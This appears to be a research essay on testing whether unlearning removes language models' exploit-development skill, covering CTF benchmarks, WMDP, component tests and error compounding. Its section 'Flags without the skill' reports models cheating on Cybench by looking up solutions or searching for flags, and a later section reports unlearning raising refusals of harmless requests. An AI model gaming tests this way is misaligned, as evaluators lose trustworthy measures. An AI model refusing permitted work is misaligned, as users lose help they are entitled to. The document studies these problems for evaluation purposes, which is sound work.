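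A test on which the original model scores 100% can still reveal a large loss of skill, but it's worse at revealing a partial one. A model might get much worse at attacking difficult targets and still solve every task in Cybench, so the evaluator would conclude that unlearning had done nothing. Longer exercises leave more room above models' current scores. On Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial network from the UK's AI Security Institute, the best of five models in Doroshenko's list completed 1.4 steps on average. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that CTFs may be near saturation, and recommends environments with active defenders.

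### Do questions and flags rank models the same way?

If multiple-choice scores predicted capture-the-flag results, evaluators would not need to run agents. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results from both kinds of test for the same four models. They were Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model that Meta was deciding whether to release, and three open models that were already available to download.

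The question-answering test was WMDP's cybersecurity section. For the agentic tests, Meta gave each model a simple scaffold with one tool for shell commands and another for Python code. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each task and passed if any of them succeeded. Besides Cybench, the agentic tests included 12 private tasks on exploiting compiled programs and ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a website where people learn to break into computers. On the Hack The Box machines, Meta told the model which steps to take, and if it failed one, gave it the correct result so that it could try the next.

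| Model | WMDP-Cyber (%) | Cybench flags (of 40) | Private exploit tasks (of 12) | Hack The Box steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 2 | 53.7 |
| Code World Model | 63.6 | 10 | 1 | 41.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 2 | 41.9 |

The models' rankings on WMDP and Cybench are nearly reversed. Llama 4 Maverick did best on the WMDP questions but got the fewest flags on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b did worst on the questions and got the most flags. The nine-point gap on WMDP is well outside the margin of error of about two points. The four-flag gap on Cybench is much less certain, since luck on a few tasks could produce it. Meta's figures therefore show that a clear lead in knowledge gave Maverick no visible advantage in getting flags, but not that knowing more makes a model worse at hacking.

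In the Hack The Box column, by contrast, the two models that scored highest on WMDP also completed the most steps. This may be because Meta did the planning and filled in the steps the models failed, so the models faced only short problems, where background knowledge matters more. Four models are far too few to tell. None of them fully compromised any of the ten machines, though they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps.

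The comparison weakens the case for using WMDP as a proxy for the skill. But the four models differ in training, size and how much they reason before acting, so unlearning could still lower both knowledge and skill within a single model. Checking this would require running the agentic tests on the same model before and after unlearning.

### Single offensive skills and long scenarios

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) pairs short tasks with long ones. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, and Reflection AI built it mainly for coding and agentic work. The company tested Beam and other models on 50 private capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI systems for security risks. Forty of these, the Atomic Challenges, each test one offensive skill in isolation. The other ten, from CyScenarioBench, require the model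 to scout a target, find a flaw, develop an exploit and continue after the break-in, all in one run. The model works alone on a sealed-off machine, can issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and gets credit only for the exact flag.

Irregular rates 14 of the challenges easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert. Beam solved nine of the easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, and it failed the expert one. Reflection AI calls Beam reliable at routine exploitation. That seems generous, because most of the models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. The two strongest models solved 31 of the 50. No model solved more than six of the hard challenges, and the long scenarios remained mostly unsolved. In Irregular's own evaluation, Beam averaged between 43% and 60%, depending on the category of single task, and completed no long scenario.

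A model with no special difficulty combining skills could easily get Beam's result, because errors accumulate over a multi-stage task. If a scenario has five stages, each as hard as a typical single task, a model that passes each stage 60% of the time will complete the scenario with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. It has roughly a 44% chance of failing all ten scenarios in a set of ten. At 43% per stage, that chance rises to about 86%. To tell whether Beam has the individual skills but can't combine them, an evaluator would need each model's success rate on the individual stages of the same scenarios. Cybench's subtasks are meant to provide roughly this measurement.

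The 40 single-skill challenges also test composite skills, in the sense used here. Irregular counts exploiting a flaw in one compiled program as a single offensive skill, but doing so requires programming and debugging. A developer who has removed exploit development should want scores on both sets of challenges to fall. If only the long scenarios became impossible, the model could still write exploits one at a time, and a person could link them together. Neither set can show that the model is still a good programmer.

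ExploitBench grades exploit development in tiers, so it comes closer to separating ordinary from offensive work. Anthropic's *exploit evals* reports that every model tested could at least reach or trigger the known flaws in ExploitBench's 41 environments, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made progress towards turning them into exploits. Triggering a known flaw is much like what a programmer does to reproduce a bug before fixing it, so a model's developer might want it to keep the ability tested in the lowest tier after unlearning and lose the others.

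Reflection AI says it kept exploit collections, malware source code and practical attack instructions out of Beam's training data, and then trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Beam still solved about half of the medium challenges. Lang and colleagues argue that cleaning the training data can't remove a harmful ability that arises from many scattered training signals, and Beam's result is consistent with that. But Reflection AI didn't report results for an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data, so the filtering may have lowered Beam's score considerably. Some of the excluded material may also have slipped through.

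### Flags without the skill

A flag is convincing evidence only if the model got it by exploiting the flaw. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench, with web search available, and checked every run for cheating. They defined cheating as looking online for a published solution, or searching the agent's own machine for the flag or the test's internal files. A language model judged each transcript, a program searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

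When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models captured 210 flags, 78 of them (37.1%) in runs that involved cheating. Counting only passes without cheating lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. GPT-5.4 captured ten flags, only two of them without cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating, with one reporting it in 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to the absence of any rule against it in their baseline runs.

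An evaluator who accepted these flags as evidence of skill could wrongly conclude that unlearning had failed when the model had only looked up the answer. Counting every cheated pass as a failure would also be a mistake, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes and 11 cheated ones in the baseline runs. With a strict warning against cheating, it had 14 clean passes and no cheated ones. It is best to treat a cheated pass as a missing result and rerun the task without internet access. Warnings alone aren't enough, since 11 of the 185 passes under the strictest wording still involved cheating.

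These findings also cast some doubt on the perfect scores. Kouremetis and colleagues note that Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's near-100% result without reporting an audit for cheating. When Kouremetis and colleagues ran the model under their strictest warning, it solved 17 of the 23 tasks without cheating. But their set-up differed from Anthropic's, and they allowed only one attempt of up to 30 minutes, so the lower score doesn't show that cheating produced the near-100% result.

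A model can also memorise solutions during training. Zhang and colleagues note that, on a different set of CTF tasks, a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score in a competition's 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. They chose recent competitions for Cybench to avoid this problem, but those ran between 2022 and 2024, so newer models may well have been trained on the published solutions. This can make unlearning look more successful than it was, because erasing memorised solutions will lower the Cybench score even if the model is still as good at exploiting flaws it hasn't seen. Private challenges such as Irregular's are therefore a better choice.

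### The skill without flags

The opposite error, where a capable model gets no flag, is more dangerous when the claim is that a skill has been removed. A poor scaffold can cause this error. Zhang and colleagues tried several scaffolds with three attempts per task and found that the scaffolds' effects varied by model. Replacing the standard scaffold with one that gave the model a fuller terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. Reflection AI acknowledges that it hadn't tuned Beam's scaffold for security work and that a stronger one could raise the scores substantially. Meta says the same of its two-tool set-up.

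Evaluators need to use the same scaffold before and after unlearning, but that may not be enough. They will usually have adjusted the scaffold until the original model worked well with it. If unlearning slightly changes how the model formats its commands, the model may fail for that reason alone, and a few small adjustments might restore much of its score.

Time limits raise a similar problem. Meta chose a 15-minute limit because successful attempts typically finished well before then, which is sensible for models that already know how to proceed. A model that has lost its knowledge of standard attacks and has to work everything out from its general programming ability would probably be slower. An evaluator who bases the limit on the original model's successes could therefore miss the model rebuilding the skill, which is what the evaluator should be looking for.

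A model can also score zero because it doesn't attempt the task. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their models that they were security experts assessing a system's vulnerabilities, because some had refused in early trials. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy for a task without carrying it out, and suggested that this may partly explain why it got no flags on the hard Cybench tasks. An unlearning method that teaches a model to refuse, or to describe a strategy without carrying it out, will lower its CTF score but may leave the skill intact.

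### The floor problem

The small models in most unlearning studies may be too weak for these tasks even before unlearning, and newer work often has the same limitation. *AGT^AO* (2026) unlearns Zephyr-7B and compares its written answers to WMDP-Cyber questions, rating a fluent refusal highest. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) also targets cybersecurity, but measures the result with WMDP, general knowledge questions and school mathematics problems.

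Llama 3 70B, which is about ten times the size of Zephyr, solved two of the 40 Cybench tasks in 2024. A 7-billion-parameter model of that generation would probably have solved none. If a model scores zero before unlearning, a zero afterwards is no evidence of removal. A slightly higher starting score hardly helps. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task and unlearning doesn't change this, it will still solve none of the 40 about one time in eight (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13), so a drop from two solved tasks to none could easily be luck.

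An evaluator can avoid near-zero scores by choosing easier tasks. InterCode-CTF, for example, uses problems for secondary-school students that took its creators 3.5 minutes each on average. But a model might solve these with little more than ordinary programming, so they may not require the skill that the developer wanted to remove. Partial credit for subtasks also helps, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of question tests.

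Starting with a stronger model is the better solution, and it is now practical. Code World Model has open weights and only 32 billion parameters, and it captured ten Cybench flags when given ten attempts at each task. A drop from ten flags to none would be hard to attribute to chance, but a drop to seven would be very weak evidence of removal.

### Has anyone tested an unlearned model this way?

No published study seems to have run a language model on CTF or comparable agentic hacking tasks both before and after unlearning, even though researchers have had unlearning methods aimed at cybersecurity and a public set of CTF tasks since 2024. So nobody has directly measured whether the large falls in WMDP-Cyber scores come with any loss of the ability to develop exploits.

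A few studies come close. Easley and Farquhar tested their method on a model with a planted habit of writing insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2025. They had the model write code, including in a programming language that the defenders hadn't used, and separately checked that it could still write harmless code. This tests behaviour instead of knowledge, and it covers both the removed skill and the abilities that should remain, but inserting flaws on cue is much simpler than developing an exploit. *OBLIVION* (2026) examines whether an agent can rebuild a skill that its operator has revoked. Most of that skill is in the software around the model, such as helper programs, saved memories and records of earlier tasks, so the results are more about cleaning up a deployed system than changing a model's parameters.

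*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that nobody can currently certify that an unlearning method has removed knowledge rather than concealed it. CTF tests alone wouldn't certify this either, because a model can miss a flag for many reasons. But they could quickly refute a claim of removal. If the model captured a few flags on new tasks without cheating, that would show it can still do what the developer says it can't.

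BountyBench can be used to test whether a model has lost attack skills but kept useful ones on the same software. It measures how often an agent can exploit flaws in 25 real open-source systems and how often it can patch them. The Stanford AI Lab reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 32.5% on exploiting and 90% on patching, while three agents with custom scaffolds were more balanced, scoring 40–67.5% on exploiting and 45–60% on patching. Attack and defence scores can therefore differ widely even without unlearning. An agent that declined to attack would show a similar gap, so researchers studying unlearning would need to read the failed runs as well as count them.

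## How can one check that the component abilities survived?

Exploit development is easy to remove if other abilities can be lost with it, since a model that writes gibberish can't develop exploits. But the developer also claims that the model can still program, debug and do the other useful parts of the work. Papers on unlearning usually support this second claim with a general exam score, most often MMLU.

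### Why a stable average is weak evidence

MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, including US history, law and medicine. Researchers often pool the results into one percentage and treat a stable score as a sign that unlearning did not damage other abilities, as in *ICCU* (2026). Turani and colleagues report a drop of less than a point, which is typical of methods that appear successful. A badly broken model will usually have a low pooled score, but a model could lose an ability that only a few of the questions test with little change in its score.

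*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists the subject scores behind the one-point fall in Zephyr-7B's MMLU average after RMU. Computer security fell from 65% to 45%, and virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Computer security has only 100 questions, so losing 20 of them lowers the pooled score by about 0.14 points, and even a fall to 25% would have lowered it by less than 0.3 points. With an earlier version of the method, which Li and colleagues called Cut, computer security fell by 13 points and the overall score by 1.5.

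It's hard to say how much of this is damage. Some of the computer security questions may cover knowledge that RMU was supposed to remove, in which case the score ought to fall. Conversely, Easley and Farquhar found harmless questions in WMDP-Cyber, including some about compressing files and running jobs in the background, which any programmer might need to know. A developer has to decide which abilities to keep before looking at the scores, because afterwards it is tempting to call every loss intentional.

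MMLU also tests knowledge rather than practical ability. Zephyr's score on college computer science fell by just one point, but a model can answer those questions without being able to write working code.

### A component test set for exploit development

A better approach is to give the model harmless tasks that each depend mainly on one component ability. There seems to be no standard set of such tasks for exploit development, but one might look like this. The margins are illustrative.

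| Component ability | Harmless task | Score | Margin | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Write a short program from a description | Share of programs that pass hidden tests | 3 points | An exploit is itself a program, and customers use this ability most |
| Debugging | Find and repair the fault in a failing program | Share of repairs that pass hidden tests | 3 points | Exploits seldom work first time, and neither does other software |
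| Reading unfamiliar code | Predict what a function will return, or find where a value changes | Share of correct answers | 5 points | Finding a flaw starts with understanding somebody else's program |
| Networking | Get two programs on a private test network to exchange messages | Share of working connections | 5 points | Many targets are reachable only over a network |
| Defensive review | Find the unsafe line in a piece of code and rewrite it safely | Share of flaws fixed, with a penalty for false alarms | 10 points | Secure programming needs it, but it overlaps most with the removed skill |

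Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has unlearned exploits may also become worse at recognising flaws, so the margin is widest for defensive review. A developer who sells a code-review tool might insist on a much smaller margin for review and accept a larger one for networking.

Each test must be large enough to support its margin. Suppose the evaluator gives the model 400 debugging tasks before and after unlearning, and the result changes on 10% of them, in either direction. The standard error of the change is then about √(0.10/400), or 1.6 percentage points, and the true loss could plausibly exceed the measured loss by 2.6 points (the one-sided 95% limit). A measured loss of up to 2.4 points would therefore satisfy a five-point margin. A three-point margin would allow a measured loss of only 0.4 points, so the first two tests in the table need closer to 1,000 tasks each. With only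 100 tasks, even a measured loss of zero would be compatible with a true loss of five points, so a result of "no significant difference" on a small test doesn't prove that an ability survived.

The model also has to stay within the margin on every component, because an average of the five scores can hide a large loss in one of them, as the overall MMLU score can. Even losses within the margin can add up when a task needs all the abilities at once.

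The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SUITE, that shows how retain tests can mislead. SUITE tests facts rather than skills, but its design suits skills well too. For a topic such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster, it sorts the questions about other matters into 16 tiers, from other facts about the same shuttle to unrelated accidents and space missions. It also includes questions that share only a word with the topic (the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench) or only a form (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres).

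These are some of the results, in percent, for a three-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning the disaster. All the training used data from an earlier benchmark.

| Version | General knowledge | Nearest facts | Distant topics | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 44 | 47.6 | 70 |
| RMU | 84 | 0 | 44.8 | 56 |
| NPO | 85 | 16 | 38.0 | 58 |

An evaluator who tested only general knowledge would have approved both methods. One of the shared-word questions asks which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered L, while the RMU model wrote "Answer" repeatedly.

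Peleg and colleagues also show why an evaluator shouldn't reuse the retain examples from unlearning. On retain questions that were also in its training data, the NPO model's score rose from 27.7% to 76.5%. On new questions about nearby topics, its score fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. A component test for exploit development therefore needs new programs to debug. Some prompts should use security vocabulary in an innocent sense, as in a request to log a message's payload or to use dependency injection, an ordinary way of organising a program.

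### Removing mathematics or Python

Most unlearning experiments target facts, but a few target skills. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to make models forget school mathematics, Python programming or the comprehension of one language. They used two methods, neither of which needs any training, and both of which work on the feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer turns its input z into an output by computing

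FFL(z) = W_down σ(W_up z)

Each number in W_up z belongs to one neuron and is called its pre-activation. The function σ then turns it into an activation, and W_down combines the activations into the layer's output. (Newer models add a gate to this, but the idea is the same.)

The first method, Neuron Adjust, changes neurons one at a time. The developer runs the model on problems that use the unwanted skill and on problems that use the skill to keep, and records each neuron's average pre-activation and its spread on both, (μ_f, σ_f) and (μ_r, σ_r). When somebody later uses the model and a neuron takes the value v, the method checks which set of problems v resembles more. If it resembles the skill to keep, v stays as it is. Otherwise the method will probably replace it with

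v′ = μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f)/σ_f

which takes v's position relative to the unwanted skill's average and puts it at the mirror-image position around the other average. The chance of replacement grows with how strongly v resembles the unwanted skill. For mathematics and Python, Li, Sun and Weng applied this to between 0.5% and 3% of neurons, choosing those whose averages differed most.

The second method, Key Space Detection, treats all the activations in a layer as one point in a space with one dimension per neuron. It builds a box around the points that the unwanted problems produce, extending α standard deviations from their average in every dimension. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α = 15 enclosed nearly all the mathematics problems, and no Python problem fell inside until α passed 20. If a user's request lands in the box, the system stops and returns "Your query is not valid."

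For most of the skills, Key Space Detection cut performance on the target by more than 80% relative to the original model, while other skills and MMLU fell by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust was less precise. When it made the model forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, it also substantially reduced comprehension of at least one other language. These figures probably make the methods look slightly better than they are, because Li, Sun and Weng ran each experiment three times and reported the best result.

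The retained skills in these experiments aren't components of the removed ones. A model doesn't need Python to work out how many apples are left in a basket, or German to read Hindi. Mathematics and Python may share some basic reasoning, but neither is a component of the other. Exploit development is a harder case because someone developing an exploit makes many of the same requests as someone fixing a bug. A box large enough to catch those requests would probably block ordinary debugging, and a smaller one would miss much of the exploit work. Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that when one skill depends heavily on another, removing either while keeping the other needs finer analysis than theirs.

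Key Space Detection is also a form of suppression, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Both the retained skills and the skill it targets survive wherever the box doesn't block them.

### Pruning away the ability to code

Earlier work by Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, did change the parameters. Their method, selective pruning, deletes neurons that are active mainly when the model uses the unwanted skill:

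- Run the model on a forget dataset, such as computer code, and on a retain dataset, such as general text with most of the code filtered out.
- Measure each neuron's importance to each dataset, usually as the average size of its activation.
- Divide its importance to the forget dataset by its importance to the retain dataset.
- Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios by setting their weights to zero.
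- Measure again and repeat, for up to 50 rounds.

The measurement is repeated because other neurons sometimes take over the work of deleted ones. On the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting the next piece of code had fallen by about 80% by the time accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. Stopping when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5% reduced accuracy on code by only around 35%.

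General text is even less a component of programming than mathematics is, but another of their comparisons is more relevant. They tried to remove Python while keeping programming in general, and found the two harder to separate than code and ordinary text. Other programming languages share many of Python's ideas, such as loops, variables and functions, so it makes sense that deleting the neurons for Python would damage them too. Li, Sun and Weng used selective pruning as a comparison, and it removed mathematics while keeping Python fairly well. But when they tried to remove Python and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. They suspect that the two skills share neurons.

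These results suggest that removing a skill does more damage to a retained ability the closer the two are, though so few pairs of skills have been compared that this can't be established as a rule. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is a better model for exploit development because multiplication actually uses addition, and some methods badly damaged addition there too.

Pochinkov and Schoots also caution that their pruned model may have lost its understanding of programming, or only its ability to handle text laid out like code. Next-word accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but component tests could. An evaluator might describe a procedure in plain English, ask the model what the procedure would output, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same procedure written as code.

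### Understanding French without writing it

A study at ICML 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, separated two much closer abilities. Its experiment uses a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that describes a model's internal activation as a combination of features. Each feature is a fixed direction that ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as text in French. For an activation h, the strengths of the features are

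a(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains that perhaps a few hundred of the tens of thousands of available features are active at once. Researchers can suppress one feature and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Suppressing a single French feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model could still understand French, and its general reasoning, as measured by MMLU, remained intact. This is an unusually clean result if writing French is the forget test and reading it is the retain test. But the study calls the intervention shallow because it changes what the model tends to write without changing what it knows.

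Reading French takes much of the same vocabulary and grammar as writing it, so the model probably still had most of what it needed to write French. Suppressing a feature also leaves part of the activation h untouched, because the autoencoder never describes h perfectly. According to *Language Defaults Before Content*, interventions on features cannot affect the part it leaves out.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a model that can recognise an unsafe line of code but won't write the attack, since those two abilities are related somewhat as reading and writing are. But it also means that excellent component scores aren't evidence that the skill was removed rather than suppressed, since a method may leave every component intact because it has changed very little.

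### Damage in unexpected places

A developer might hope to save effort by testing only the abilities most similar to the removed skill. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, give a reason not to. They took 21 multiple-choice tasks and reduced each question to two options. For each task, they first trained Llama-2-7B on the correct answers, then tried to make it forget the task by training it on randomly chosen ones. They measured forgetting on new questions with

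forget ratio = (A₁ − A₂) / (A₁ − ½)

where A₁ is the accuracy after the correct training and A₂ is the accuracy after the random training. A task that falls from 90% to 50% has a ratio of 1, while one that falls from 90% to 86% has a ratio of 0.1.

Training the model on random answers had very different effects on different tasks. Afterward, the model still got 86% right on a set of easy science questions, but its accuracy fell to 50% on RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

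Models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly, but began to guess on tasks like RTE. On many tasks, performance fell more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task. How much a model forgot depended largely on the task used for testing, and much less on the task it was trained to forget. The pattern was broadly the same in two other models and when the training used reversed answers instead of random ones.

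If unlearning exploit development worked this way, the model might remain good at exploits but become worse at something apparently unrelated, such as following a specification. This is a crude form of unlearning, and damage from more targeted methods may spread less. In Peleg and colleagues' experiment, RMU mostly damaged the nearest facts and did little damage further away. But an evaluator can't know beforehand how far the damage will spread, so the component set needs abilities both close to security and far from it.

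Predicting which abilities are likely to be damaged could help an evaluator decide which tests to make larger. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found that models forgot a task more readily if they had been less confident in their answers to it, or if its questions produced similar internal activations. The task's difficulty didn't predict forgetting. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares a model's internal features before and after a change to predict which subjects the model will do worse in, and tests this on models unlearned with RMU. The evaluator still has to run the tests to find out how much the model lost.

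Some of the lost abilities may also be easy to restore. After random training, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations could still identify correct answers about as well as before. A low component score, like a low exploit score, can therefore come from suppression.

### Tasks that mix what to forget with what to keep

Most benchmarks put the material to forget and the material to keep in separate questions, but real requests often combine them. For example, a program's maintainer might paste in a report of a security flaw that explains how an attacker could exploit it, and ask the model to fix the flaw. The model then has to use its debugging ability on text that closely resembles what it has unlearned.

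Thaker and colleagues ran a simple version of this check by asking two questions at once about TOFU's invented authors. The first was about an author the model should have forgotten, and the second was about one it should remember. A model retrained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, so a model can lack one answer and still give the other. One unlearned model refused to answer either question. Another, which uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, answered both correctly, although it should have forgotten the first author. Both unlearned models had performed well on the remembered authors when the questions were asked separately.

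Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, extended the test to four benchmarks. A typical prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror, and then asks for the name of a kingdom in a different series of books. They compared the answer with what the original model wrote when given only the second question, and calculated what fraction of that original answer reappeared in the same order. These are some of the scores when the question to keep came alone and when it came in a pair:

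| Material to forget | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.06 |
| Famous people | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.05 |

The drops are large, but unlearning may not account for all of them. Hu and colleagues don't give the original model's score on the paired questions, which might also have dropped. In their own example, the original model stated Euler's theorem quite differently when the prompt also contained a question about a virus. Much of the WMDP models' output was very unnatural even when they answered harmless questions alone, so it is uncertain how much worse the paired questions made them.

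A second experiment is easier to interpret. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the material RMU unlearns. The correct option remained, and the original model generally did slightly better, but the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by 28% across MMLU. When Hu and colleagues used a longer list of terms, the RMU model's score dropped from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the scores of models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO changed by less than a point. The RMU model still had the knowledge to answer questions on subjects such as abstract algebra, but RMU scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, and a single term from such text may be enough to trigger this.

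An evaluator can build the same check into the component set by presenting each task in three ways: on its own, with irrelevant security terms added, and next to a request for the removed skill. Only the answer to the harmless part counts towards the component score. The evaluator also has to test the original model on all three versions, to distinguish damage from the removal from the ordinary difficulty of answering two questions at once.

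### When the model refuses instead of failing

Component tests can also exaggerate the damage. If a model declines every request that sounds like hacking, it will fail many debugging and defensive review tasks that it could easily have done.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, measured how often models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, using 250 requests such as how to kill a computer process. Llama-3.1-8B refused 4.0% of them before safety training. A method that combines unlearning with training to refuse raised this to 29.6%, and the worst method raised it to 35.6%. MMLU fell by less than half a point in both cases. Such large increases aren't inevitable, since another method reached only 5.2% and RMU slightly lowered the refusal rate of a different model, Mistral.

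The same study found that training on 100 harmful requests also protected the models against harmful requests outside the training set, which it calls a ripple effect. The study suggests that this happens partly because harmful answers resemble one another inside the model and form a cluster apart from harmless ones. Exploits may not separate so neatly from other code, because they look much like it. Training a model not to write exploits could easily weaken its debugging too.

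MMLU is a poor way to detect refusals because evaluators usually just take the likeliest letter, so the model never gets a chance to decline. A test that asks for working code does give it that chance, but an automatic scorer records a refusal as a failure. To separate the two, the evaluator can sort the failed runs into refusals, incoherent output and genuine attempts that went wrong. If the model refuses a fraction r of the tasks and solves a fraction c of the rest, its score is

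S = (1 − r) · c

Suppose a model solved 80% of debugging tasks before unlearning and 56% afterwards. If it now refuses 30% of the tasks and solves 80% of the others, refusals account for the whole drop. This calculation could mislead if the refused tasks were unusually hard or easy, so the evaluator should also reword those tasks and retest the model. For example, a faulty program that checks passwords could be changed to check recipe names while keeping the same fault. If the model repairs the new program, it still has the ability.

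The developer should compare S with the margin, because a refusal doesn't help a customer who wants a bug fixed. But the score on the reworded tasks better indicates whether the model could rebuild exploit development from its component abilities, because a model that refuses 30% of debugging requests may still be as good at debugging as before.

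## Does failing the composite task show that the skill is gone?

Suppose a changed model does slightly worse than before on its component tests and fails every exploit task. The small drop in component ability may be enough to explain the failure, because a long task gives a small weakness many chances to spoil the result. The failure therefore doesn't by itself show that the developer removed the composite skill and kept its components.

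### How small losses multiply

Take a task with n steps, where the model gets each step right with probability p and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the model gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p³, and all of them with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps:

- At p = 0.95, the model succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.
- At p = 0.80, it succeeds with probability 0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

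A loss of 15 points per step cuts the success rate from about 36% to about 1.2%. On 40 such tasks, with one attempt at each, an evaluator would expect about 14 successes before the change and fewer than one after it. Even if p falls only to 0.92, which is within the three-point margin suggested earlier for programming and debugging, the success rate falls by almost half, to 19%.

The same formula gives the longest task a model can finish with success rate s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets pᴴ = s and solves for H, which gives H = ln s / ln p. With s = 0.5, H is 13.5 steps at p = 0.95 and 3.1 steps at p = 0.80. The damaged model would still finish a three-step task about half the time, so an evaluator who included some short exploit tasks would see that much of the skill remained.

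A low success rate is less of an obstacle to someone who can try again. At p = 0.80, one attempt fails with probability 1 − 0.0115 = 0.9885, and 200 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9885²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10, so at least one succeeds about 90% of the time. The original model reaches roughly the same figure in five attempts. After the change, an exploit therefore takes about 40 times as many attempts but is still achievable.

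### When the steps affect one another

In practice, steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them on every turn to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them had the right total less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues confirmed the second cause by planting errors in the record of earlier turns. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way. For the others, pⁿ overestimates accuracy on the whole task if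 the evaluator measures p on isolated steps.

Error correction has the opposite effect. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its failed steps, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r. With r = 0.75, a p of 0.80 becomes 0.95, and success on the whole task rises from 1.2% to 36%. The original model would also improve, from 36% to 78%, so the drop that unlearning causes would look much less like removal. But repairing one's own mistakes is largely debugging, so a method that damages debugging lowers both p and r. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared failed runs by older and newer agents and found the newer ones much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

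Success rates on tasks of different lengths aren't enough to work out the risk of failure at each step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR measured a ratio of between a quarter and a sixth, which might suggest that the risk falls as a run goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve of success rate against task length. To learn how the risk changes within a task, evaluators have to run it more than once, and even then they need assumptions that they can't check against the data.

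### When the attempts resemble one another

The 90% figure also assumes that every attempt at every task has the same 1.2% chance, which is rarely true of an average over a test set. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the expected share of tasks solved within k attempts as

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

where pᵢ is the chance of solving task i in one attempt and E is the average over tasks. If every task has a 1.2% chance, 200 attempts at each will solve about 90% of the tasks. If one task in ten has a 12% chance and the rest have none, the single-attempt average is the same, but 200 attempts will solve only 10%.

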